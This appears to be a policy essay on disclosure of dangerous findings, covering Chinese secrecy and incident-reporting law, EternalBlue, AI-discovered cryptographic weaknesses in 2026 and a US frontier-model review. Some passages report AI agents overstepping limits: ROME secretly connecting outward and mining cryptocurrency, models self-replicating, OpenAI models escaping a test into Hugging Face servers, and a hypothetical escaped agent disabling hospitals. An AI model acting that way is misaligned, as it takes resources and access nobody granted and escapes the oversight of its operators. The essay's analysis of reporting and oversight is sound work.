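To prevent a repeat of SARS, China built an online system for hospitals to report suspected cases directly to the national disease control centre. It also passed regulations on public health emergencies and set up a system meant to release information within two hours, according to *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics*.

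In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned other doctors in a private chat group about patients with an illness that resembled SARS. On 3 January the police made him sign a statement that he had "seriously disrupted social order". *Truth Distancing?*, an article on whistleblowing, notes that Chinese law punishes people for spreading rumours but does not define a rumour. Doctors are especially exposed to that charge if they report a new disease before anyone has confirmed it.

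Fear of blame also slowed official reports. *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* describes local governments that could not tell whether they faced a pandemic or an ordinary viral pneumonia, so they reported good news to their superiors and withheld bad news. A faster reporting system does not help much if the officials who have to use it expect to suffer for doing so.

The WHO's power to use unofficial reports did work. Its staff picked up news of the Wuhan cluster from open sources on 31 December, the day after the city's health authorities sent urgent notices to hospitals. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January, later than the 24 hours allowed but far sooner than in 2003. China did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

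The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, reported in May 2021. It judged that the COVID-19 outbreak probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before the WHO declared one. It found the alert system too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus, and the International Health Regulations too cautious because they constrained rapid action. It faulted China and the WHO, but also other governments, most of which waited to see what would happen after the declaration. The panel described February 2020 as a lost month.

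The panel recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. Governments accepted neither proposal. The amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also set up new financing arrangements and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The 24-hour deadline for notifying the WHO still starts when the government has completed its assessment. Like China, the United States guards its independence on health emergencies, and it rejected the amendments in July 2025.

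### State secrets and "work secrets"

China's secrecy rules now rest on the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which took effect on 1 May 2024. It defines state secrets as matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a set period. Its categories include secrets about science and technology, secrets about economic and social development, and any other matters that the national secrecy department designates. Such matters are state secrets if a leak could harm national security and interests in fields such as politics, the economy, defence and foreign affairs.

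Unlike the American rules, the Chinese definition of a state secret can cover information that the government neither owns nor controls, and the law requires every company and citizen to guard state secrets. Even so, an AI company's log file becomes secret only if someone takes it through the classification procedure, and the article on setting secrecy levels concerns matters that "organs and units" produce, meaning state bodies and institutions connected with them. An accident at a private developer might well stay outside the system until an agency took an interest in it.

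The law limits secrecy to what is necessary and reasonable, and anything that other laws require to be disclosed must be disclosed. Officials can be disciplined for classifying something they should not have, if the consequences are serious, according to the final text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024). The same text requires state bodies to review information for secrets before publishing it. Network operators must stop transmitting suspected leaks, keep the records, report the matter and, if the authorities require it, delete the information. Under this rule, a leaked account of an AI accident could disappear from Chinese websites quite quickly.

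The revision also introduced "work secrets". Article 64 requires state bodies to protect information that is not a state secret but whose release would have "certain adverse effects". The test in an earlier draft was whether a leak would obstruct a body's work or harm national security or the public interest. The final wording is vaguer and leaves the details to separate rules.

*Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* (Geotechnopolit, 2024) argues that foreigners have made too much of this. Chinese civil servants have had to keep work secrets since a 2005 law, the category resembles America's "controlled unclassified information", and it binds officials, not businesses. These points are fair, and they help correct the idea that China invented the practice of withholding unclassified information. But Article 64 covers information that state bodies obtain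 as well as what they produce. If a developer reports an accident to a regulator, the report could become a work secret for the regulator, even though the developer remains free to talk about the accident.

### Two days to report a software flaw

Since September 2021 China has also controlled who may learn of a flaw in software or hardware. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out the main duties. The maker of a product must report a flaw to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. It must also fix the flaw and tell users if they need to act. Researchers must wait until the maker has dealt with a flaw before publishing it, unless they first assess the matter with the maker and report to the industry and public security ministries. They must publish the remedy at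 the same time as the flaw. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the two-day limit as current.

Much of this is ordinary good practice, and security researchers in many countries also wait for a patch before they publish. But in China the state learns of the flaw while it can still be exploited. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry shares reports with the police ministry and with the national computer emergency centre, whose own database is open to a group of partner organisations. One of these partners is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

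The reports' route to the intelligence service is well documented, but what the service does with them has to be inferred. Microsoft thought the rules probably explained why hacking groups based in China had begun to use more flaws that were previously unknown, although Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

The rules also bar anyone from giving unpublished details of a flaw to an overseas organisation or individual other than the product's maker. Suppose a researcher in Shanghai found a flaw that let strangers take over a Chinese AI agent used by hospitals in Brazil. She could warn the developer, which would have to warn its users if they needed to act, but she could not warn the Brazilian government herself until the flaw was public.

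These rules concern weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, so many AI dangers would fall outside them. For example, the two-day duty does not obviously apply to a test result showing that a model deceives its supervisors or can help someone make a pathogen.

### The hospital accident under Chinese law

The newest rules, the measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, cover accidents themselves. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). They mostly add detail to reporting duties already in three other laws, as Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains. The wide definition of an incident includes harm to networks, systems or data from attacks,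 human factors and software defects, according to DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025). This definition would cover an AI agent that broke a network by mistake.

China requires companies to report cybersecurity incidents rated "relatively major" or higher, but not "general" ones, according to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide for companies from Japan's trade agency, JETRO. "Relatively major" incidents include leaks of more than a million people's personal data, direct losses of at least 5 million yuan, and stoppages of at least 30 minutes across a piece of critical infrastructure.

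If the imaginary California accident had happened in Hangzhou, an escaped AI agent would have shut down a Chinese hospital group for two days. If the hospitals' network counted as critical infrastructure, the accident would fall in the highest category because the stoppage lasted more than six hours. The operator of such a network must report a relatively major incident to its supervising department and the police within an hour. According to JETRO, the limit is 30 minutes for the higher categories, and reports of those incidents must also reach the national cyberspace and police authorities. An ordinary company has four hours to report a relatively major incident to the provincial cyberspace office, and one hour for the higher categories.

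The first report must describe the system, the damage and the measures taken. If the operator can't yet explain the cause or say how the situation may develop, it has 72 hours to add that information. It must also send a full review within 30 days of finishing its response. Operators that fail in their security duties risk fines of up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are serious. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time may have its liability reduced or removed, which sensibly lowers the risk of reporting honestly.

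On paper, then, the Chinese government would know about the accident within hours, but the rest of the world might not. The measures, as JETRO describes them, require reports to the authorities but do not require anyone to publish them. Other laws require companies to tell users about data security incidents and to notify people whose personal data has leaked, though a company may skip the second notice if it has effectively prevented harm. A patient whose operation was cancelled might therefore learn that the computers had failed without learning that an AI agent was responsible.

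| Rule | Who must tell whom | Deadline | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets law (2024) | No duty to report accidents; people who discover a leak must tell the body concerned | Promptly | Only what state bodies have cleared for release |
| Rules on software flaws (2021) | The product's maker tells the industry ministry, and users who need to act | Two days for the ministry | The flaw and its remedy together, usually after a fix |
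| Incident measures (2025) | Network operators tell regulators, and in some cases the police | 30 minutes to four hours | No general duty to publish; other laws require some notices to users |

The incident measures also may not require the developer to report anything if its own systems were unharmed, even though it would know far more about the cause than the hospitals. They place the duty on network operators that suffer an incident, which in this case means the hospitals. They also do not cover an agent that escapes from a test and is caught before it does damage, or an alarming result from a test that went as planned.

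An article added to China's Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 calls for closer monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision. JETRO regards it as a statement of principle that places no direct duty on most companies. According to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the law also promises international exchange and cooperation on cyberspace governance. Such a general promise would not oblige Beijing to tell another government about a particular accident.

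### What Chinese developers have published

The public record of Chinese AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 is thin, but one good example came from a developer. At the end of 2025, researchers working with the technology company Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a long technical paper about training an AI agent called ROME. They reported that Alibaba's firewall had flagged a burst of suspicious activity from their training servers, which they traced to the agent. It had opened a concealed connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either. The paper was mainly about training methods, and outsiders would not have known about the incident if the researchers had left it out.

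Chinese institutes have published alarming test results too. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could make working copies of themselves without human help. That July the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for several kinds of danger. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", but put most of them in its middle band of concern for their ability to persuade and manipulate people.

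These publications show that Chinese researchers can sometimes discuss such dangers openly, but not how much remains unpublished. A short list of known incidents could mean that Chinese companies have had few serious accidents, that they have reported them to regulators who haven't published the reports, or that they have hidden them from everyone. Accounts could also exist in Chinese that foreigners haven't noticed. The history of SARS makes concealment plausible, but it is not evidence that any particular AI accident has happened.

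Outsiders have an advantage they lacked in Guangdong, because several leading Chinese companies release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can run and test these models, so a foreign laboratory can discover a dangerous ability in one without asking the developer or Beijing. But the laboratory could not have seen the ROME episode, which took place on the company's own servers.

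New export controls could narrow this access. On 16 October 2026 China proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through papers or open releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that its aims included preventing misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A developer that wanted to explain an accident to a foreign safety institute might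 therefore first have to ask whether the explanation contained any listed technology.

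## Flaws known to governments first: EternalBlue and the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

China's rules on software flaws let the state learn of weaknesses while attackers can still exploit them. The United States has no such rule for software makers in general, but its intelligence agencies find many flaws themselves, and each time they must choose between warning the maker and using the flaw to spy. In 2017 criminals or spies exploited a flaw that one agency had kept secret, and their worldwide attack disrupted English hospitals. In 2026 two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet and told the American government before telling the public.

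### A Windows flaw that the NSA kept

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, used a tool called EternalBlue to get into Windows computers through a flaw in the way they share files. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. Former employees told them that it had brought in extraordinary amounts of intelligence, and that officials had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft before deciding to keep it secret.

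The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had been publishing NSA tools since August 2016. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May an attacker used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and displayed a demand for money to unlock them. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack.

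Britain's National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Its *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England. WannaCry infected 34 of these trusts and disrupted the other 46 without infecting them, in some cases because staff had shut systems down as a precaution. It also infected another 603 health organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and in five areas emergency patients had to travel further. In October 2018 the Department of Health and Social Care estimated the cost at £92 million, including £72 million to repair computer systems afterwards.

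The health service deserves much of the blame. Trusts had received warnings in March and April to install the patch, and the Audit Office thought basic good practice would have prevented the attack. But trusts had only 59 days between the patch and WannaCry, which is not long for a hospital that has to test an update on its scanners first. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, trusts would have had about five years.

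The NSA's secret may have got out through its own attacks as well as through the theft. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group it called Buckeye, which others have linked to China, was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Buckeye's attack program relied partly on a flaw that Microsoft fixed in the same update as the one EternalBlue used. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after watching an NSA attack.

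### Who decides, and by what rules

In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the procedure for deciding whether to reveal a flaw. "Equities" are the interests that agencies have at stake. An earlier version had existed since 2010, mostly out of sight, and it isn't publicly known whether EternalBlue went through it. The charter sets out these steps:

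1. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, with a recommendation to reveal it or keep it. The NSA runs the secretariat.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day. Those with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
3. If any agency objects, specialists have seven working days to settle the disagreement.
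4. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which tries to reach a consensus and otherwise votes.
5. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to reveal the flaw, an agency tells the maker, within seven working days where possible. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders every year until the flaw becomes public or someone fixes it.

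The board has members from ten departments and agencies. The CIA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, have seats, but so do Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want safe software. A White House official directs the process.

The charter favours telling the maker about a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping the flaw secret. It lists four groups of considerations. The first is defence: how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The second is the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, including whether another method would serve. The last two are the damage to relations with companies and with other countries if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out.

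EternalBlue would have scored very high on the first two criteria, so the criteria alone don't show what the board should have done. They do require the board to consider how long users take to patch, which mattered more in the English hospitals than anything about the flaw itself.

The largest exception covers flaws the government learns of under a non-disclosure agreement or another arrangement with a company or a foreign government. The charter accepts that such agreements can limit what officials may reveal. A similar limit had already arisen in 2016, when the FBI paid an outside party to open a dead gunman's iPhone and then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. Sellers who want a flaw to stay useful have a reason to write such terms into their contracts.

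The charter also provides for an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, which may go to Congress. A 2019 law requires that the intelligence committees receive yearly figures. According to the first published figures, agencies revealed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which the board had considered in earlier years. The figures did not include how many flaws the government was keeping secret, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the preference for telling makers is real.

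### How long a secret flaw lasts

A government that keeps a flaw secret is relying on nobody else finding it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else does. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined a private collection of about 200 flaws and the tools built on them, and estimated that outsiders found and published about 5.7 per cent in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phones and other software, and estimated that a second person found between 15 and 20 per cent within a year.

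Suppose an agency holds a flaw for five years and the yearly chance of rediscovery stays the same. The chance that nobody else finds it in that time is the chance that nobody else finds it in one year, raised to the fifth power. At RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent a year, that is 0.943 to the fifth power, or about 0.75, so someone else finds the flaw in about 25 per cent of cases. At 20 per cent a year, it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, so someone else finds it in about 67 per cent of cases.

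| Yearly rediscovery rate | Found by others within five years | Time until half are found |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | About 25% | About 12 years |
| 20% (top of the range in *Taking Stock*) | About 67% | About 3 years |

The risk grows with the number of flaws an agency holds. If it holds ten, there is a 44 per cent chance, even at the lower rate, that others will find at least one within a year.

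The two rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. RAND counted only published rediscoveries, so it missed any made by another spy agency. *Taking Stock* covered software that many paid researchers were searching for flaws at the same time, which probably raised its rate. Neither estimate includes theft, which is how others obtained EternalBlue.

Both also predate AI models that can search for flaws at scale. Nobody has a reliable figure for the present rate of rediscovery. If it were 50 per cent a year, for illustration, 97 per cent of secret flaws would have a second discoverer within five years, and the argument for keeping them secret would be much weaker.

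Before researchers had AI, mathematical discoveries sometimes stayed secret longer than software flaws. IBM's researchers knew of a powerful method for attacking ciphers by 1974, but kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it around 1990. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency, devised essentially the encryption method now called RSA, and three researchers at MIT reinvented it four years later.

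### The cryptographic findings of 2026

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key using mathematics that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. The two main systems are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements based on different mathematics, called post-quantum standards. Moving the world's computers to them will take years.

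AI companies had published weaknesses in cryptography before. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to hide them. On 30 November the company also published work on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it had first shown this work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers.

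The company treated its findings about encryption in current use differently. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the companies, algorithms or methods, and judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". However, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a release in which the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Eight large technology companies backed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

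Three days later the two companies said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They had "promptly" told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, and were not publishing their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

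The order in which people learned of the findings is therefore fairly clear, but most of the dates are not:

| Who learned | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| US government | "Promptly" after the discoveries; private talks about AI and encryption began in the summer | The weaknesses themselves |
| Britain's cyber agency | By 3 December, through classified channels | Enough to call the discovery new and valid |
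| Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic | By 3 December | Details that its chief executive said he could not fully share |
| Other states and the public | 2 December, with more on 5 December | That the weaknesses exist, and later which two companies found them |

The date of the first talks comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They could have discussed this progress without reporting a specific weakness, so the account doesn't prove that the government knew of these findings in the summer.

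The British government is the only foreign government known to have learned the details. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had heard of the discovery from its American partner. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret to the NSA. The prime minister's office also endorsed the American assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

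What other allies knew is less clear. *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reports that Germany's cyber agency also recommended a quick switch to quantum-safe cryptography, but any agency that had read the American announcement could have given that advice. There is no public sign that the United States told China or Russia more than it announced publicly.

These arrangements resemble two intermediate options in the VEP charter, which lets officials publish protective advice without revealing the flaw and tell allied governments about it at a classified level. But the companies' statement does not mention the process, which suits a mathematical weakness badly because no single maker can issue a patch. It is also unclear whether findings held by the companies are classified, because the government may neither own nor control that information. In *Silence at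 NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), a security and privacy expert who has long criticised the agency, says that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He does not say what form the obligation takes.

### What people made of half an announcement

For about a day, even specialists could not tell what the warning was about. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked it to Anthropic's paper on lattices. The guess was natural but potentially harmful, because the paper concerned the new standards that the government wanted everyone to adopt. Whitehouse corrected it the next day, and the companies confirmed that the warning and the paper were unrelated. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, said late on 3 December that it still had confidence in the new ones, but did not name any affected algorithm.

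Outsiders tried to work out what the government was hiding. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it does not currently approve for such networks, but it allowed larger versions of RSA as a stopgap. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from this guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the rediscovery study, wrote that a reliable source had told him the same type of curve was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

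This shows how hard it is to give useful protective advice without pointing to the flaw, though it doesn't confirm which algorithm is weak. A capable foreign intelligence service could have read the same guidance and drawn the same inference, probably faster. Ordinary system administrators had the least information. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts advising businesses to change their algorithms quickly while stressing that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian worries that a panicked migration will itself take important systems down.

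Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and its price also fell sharply. Naming the algorithm might have calmed some owners and alarmed others, so it is hard to know whether fuller disclosure would have reduced the total damage.

The NSA has also tried to control further research. Reuters reported, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Anthropic had held back such work since October and Google since November, and that OpenAI had paused too, all at the agency's request. The agency was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The agency replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was protecting the companies from foreign spies (The Straits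 Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The first claim is hard to reconcile with the reported pauses, unless the agency regards this field as an exception.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Fifteen years earlier, scientists had argued over the same division between announcing a dangerous result and publishing how to reproduce it. In 2011 two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Madison, Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely spreads among humans, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

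The US government, which had helped fund the research, asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The advice was not binding. The following month flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of experiment.

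In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board reviewed revised papers and new information, and reversed itself. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised text made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air, so the virus was less alarming than the press had suggested. The board also took into account that scientists who monitor flu in birds could use the mutations as warning signs.

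It also mattered that officials had wanted to share the missing details with people who had a good reason to see them, but could not find a workable way. Many of those people were abroad, and export controls and freedom of information law were both obstacles. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, too. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him apply for an export licence.

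Michael Osterholm, one of the six board members who voted against the Fouchier paper, complained that the meeting had heard a one-sided case for publication. He had a point about the danger, because a released pathogen can't be recalled and switching to a new standard wouldn't have protected people from it.

The procedure in the bird flu dispute is a better model than the outcome. A known board gave reasons, disclosed its vote and publicly changed its position when it learned more, and foreign experts gave their views before the final decision. No such board has reviewed the cryptographic findings. The companies and the government decided between themselves what to reveal, and nobody outside knows who would have to agree before the methods could be published.

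The reversal is weaker evidence that the methods should now be published. Virologists needed to know the mutations to look for them, but most people who run a website do not need to know how an attack on elliptic curves works, because they should replace the same software either way.

### When two companies find the same kind of thing

Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which matters a good deal. The bird flu work was similar, because suppressing Fouchier's paper would have left Kawaoka's result, which he had reached by a different route. The companies didn't say in their statement how far apart their discoveries were, or whether they found the same weaknesses.

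If the two groups found the same weakness, the rates from 2017 are of little use for predicting how long it will stay secret, because both groups found it within months using AI models of similar ability, trained on much of the same published mathematics. A third company with a comparable model would probably find it too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates may be too short for this kind of mathematics, and a rival would still need to devote computing power to the right question, but every rival now knows from the December announcement that the question is worth pursuing.

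If they found different weaknesses, there may be many more to find, and hiding two would do little to stop a foreign laboratory from finding a third. In either case, keeping the secret depends more on how far American companies are ahead of everyone else than on how well they guard their files.

Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he was relying on what an American partner had told Britain, and nobody without access to classified files can check. Outsiders have reason to wonder, because NIST withdrew a random-number generator from its standards in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

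The NSA defends American networks, but it also reads foreign communications, which would be easier if it alone could exploit a weakness in widely used encryption. A Chinese or Brazilian official might therefore suspect that Washington was hiding the method in order to use it. Washington's public advice to switch is some evidence against this, because every country that follows it protects itself against the method. But an official who remembers the random-number generator may still hesitate to adopt a replacement that the same government recommends.

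### Why the companies may have been right to withhold

The argument for withholding is stronger here than it was for EternalBlue. Microsoft could fix the Windows flaw with one update, but no update can fix a weakness in the underlying mathematics, so every affected system has to move to a different kind of encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong and have excellent engineers, expect their own migration to last into the first half of 2027. An American order of June 2026 gives the government's most important systems until 2030 to change how they exchange keys, and until 2031 for digital signatures, according to Matishak and Martin. Publishing the method now would give attackers years to use it against hospitals and small banks that had not finished migrating.

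Some of the harm would also be irreparable. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A new standard protects only future messages, but with each year of delay, more of the secrets already collected lose their value before anyone can read them.

Defenders lose relatively little from the secrecy, because they can adopt the new standards without understanding the attack. Whitehouse said about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. He expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of ordinary criminals. If using the weakness takes great skill and computing power, withholding the method could keep it from those criminals for some time, even if one or two rival states find it on their own.

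This is a good argument for hiding the method, at least until most important systems have switched to other algorithms, with a date or test for ending the delay. It is a less convincing argument for hiding the names of the weak algorithms. An administrator who can replace only half of a hospital's equipment this year needs to know which half to start with, and enough hints have leaked that a hostile government probably has a shortlist. But a confirmed name would save an attacker from wasting effort on the wrong algorithm, and officials may know that the hints are misleading.

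It hardly supports stopping the research. The companies quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and people trust an encryption system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. The officials' best reply is that China could steal the companies' work, a fear VandeHei reports, and that each new result would give a spy more to take. Tighter security at the companies would reduce that risk without leaving the new standards untested. Until the pauses end, the American models best able to find a flaw in those standards may not be used to look for one, while the government is telling everyone to adopt the standards as fast as possible.

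## The unpublished United States review of frontier models

The American government learned of the cryptographic weaknesses because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to report them. It also has a standing procedure for examining new models before release, which President Trump created on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. The order is public, but officials have not published the rules they wrote under it. Within about a week of the signing, the administration told the government's main AI testing centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed.

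### How the review works

The order directs the National Security Agency and several departments to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's skill at cyber operations. They must also set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, according to the text published by the White House. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define the term further. Because the test covers only cyber abilities, the review would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its testers, if it was mediocre at breaking into networks.

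The order also calls for a voluntary framework, which has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

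Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Many accounts instead describe them as the 30 days before public release.

Developers can legally refuse, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence for new models. But refusing could be risky. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive about its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and access to both stopped worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreign users. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government had never before used this legal authority to control access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its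 new models to partners that officials had vetted.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, slightly overstates the case when it calls the framework voluntary in name only, since the order sets no penalty for staying out. But any company that had watched Anthropic lose two models for more than two weeks would think hard before declining to take part.

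Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August and went through it with invited companies three days later. People briefed on those meetings described it to reporters, and Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) has the fullest account. The framework covers closed models, which outsiders can't download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part and encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final release.

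One person familiar with the process said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The classified threshold may be more precise.

The same article reported that the framework has no procedure for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release. Such an incident had already happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The White House later sought a separate voluntary safety agreement with the companies.

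If a model tried to escape while officials were testing it during the 30 days, the officials and the developer would know, and the officials could classify the results. The order also mentions "nondisclosure requirements", but these seem meant to stop officials from leaking a company's secrets. It isn't publicly known whether the framework also stops a company from talking about what officials found.

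### A lawsuit over seven pages

The order classifies the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is also classified, although officials may share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that even if things were unclassified, the administration would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone".

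At that point, officials appeared to be withholding the framework without having classified it. They did not let company staff scan or photograph the document at the August meeting, so the firms that are supposed to follow its rules have largely had to work from memory.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the same order had called for. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, and told the court that it was not seeking classified information.

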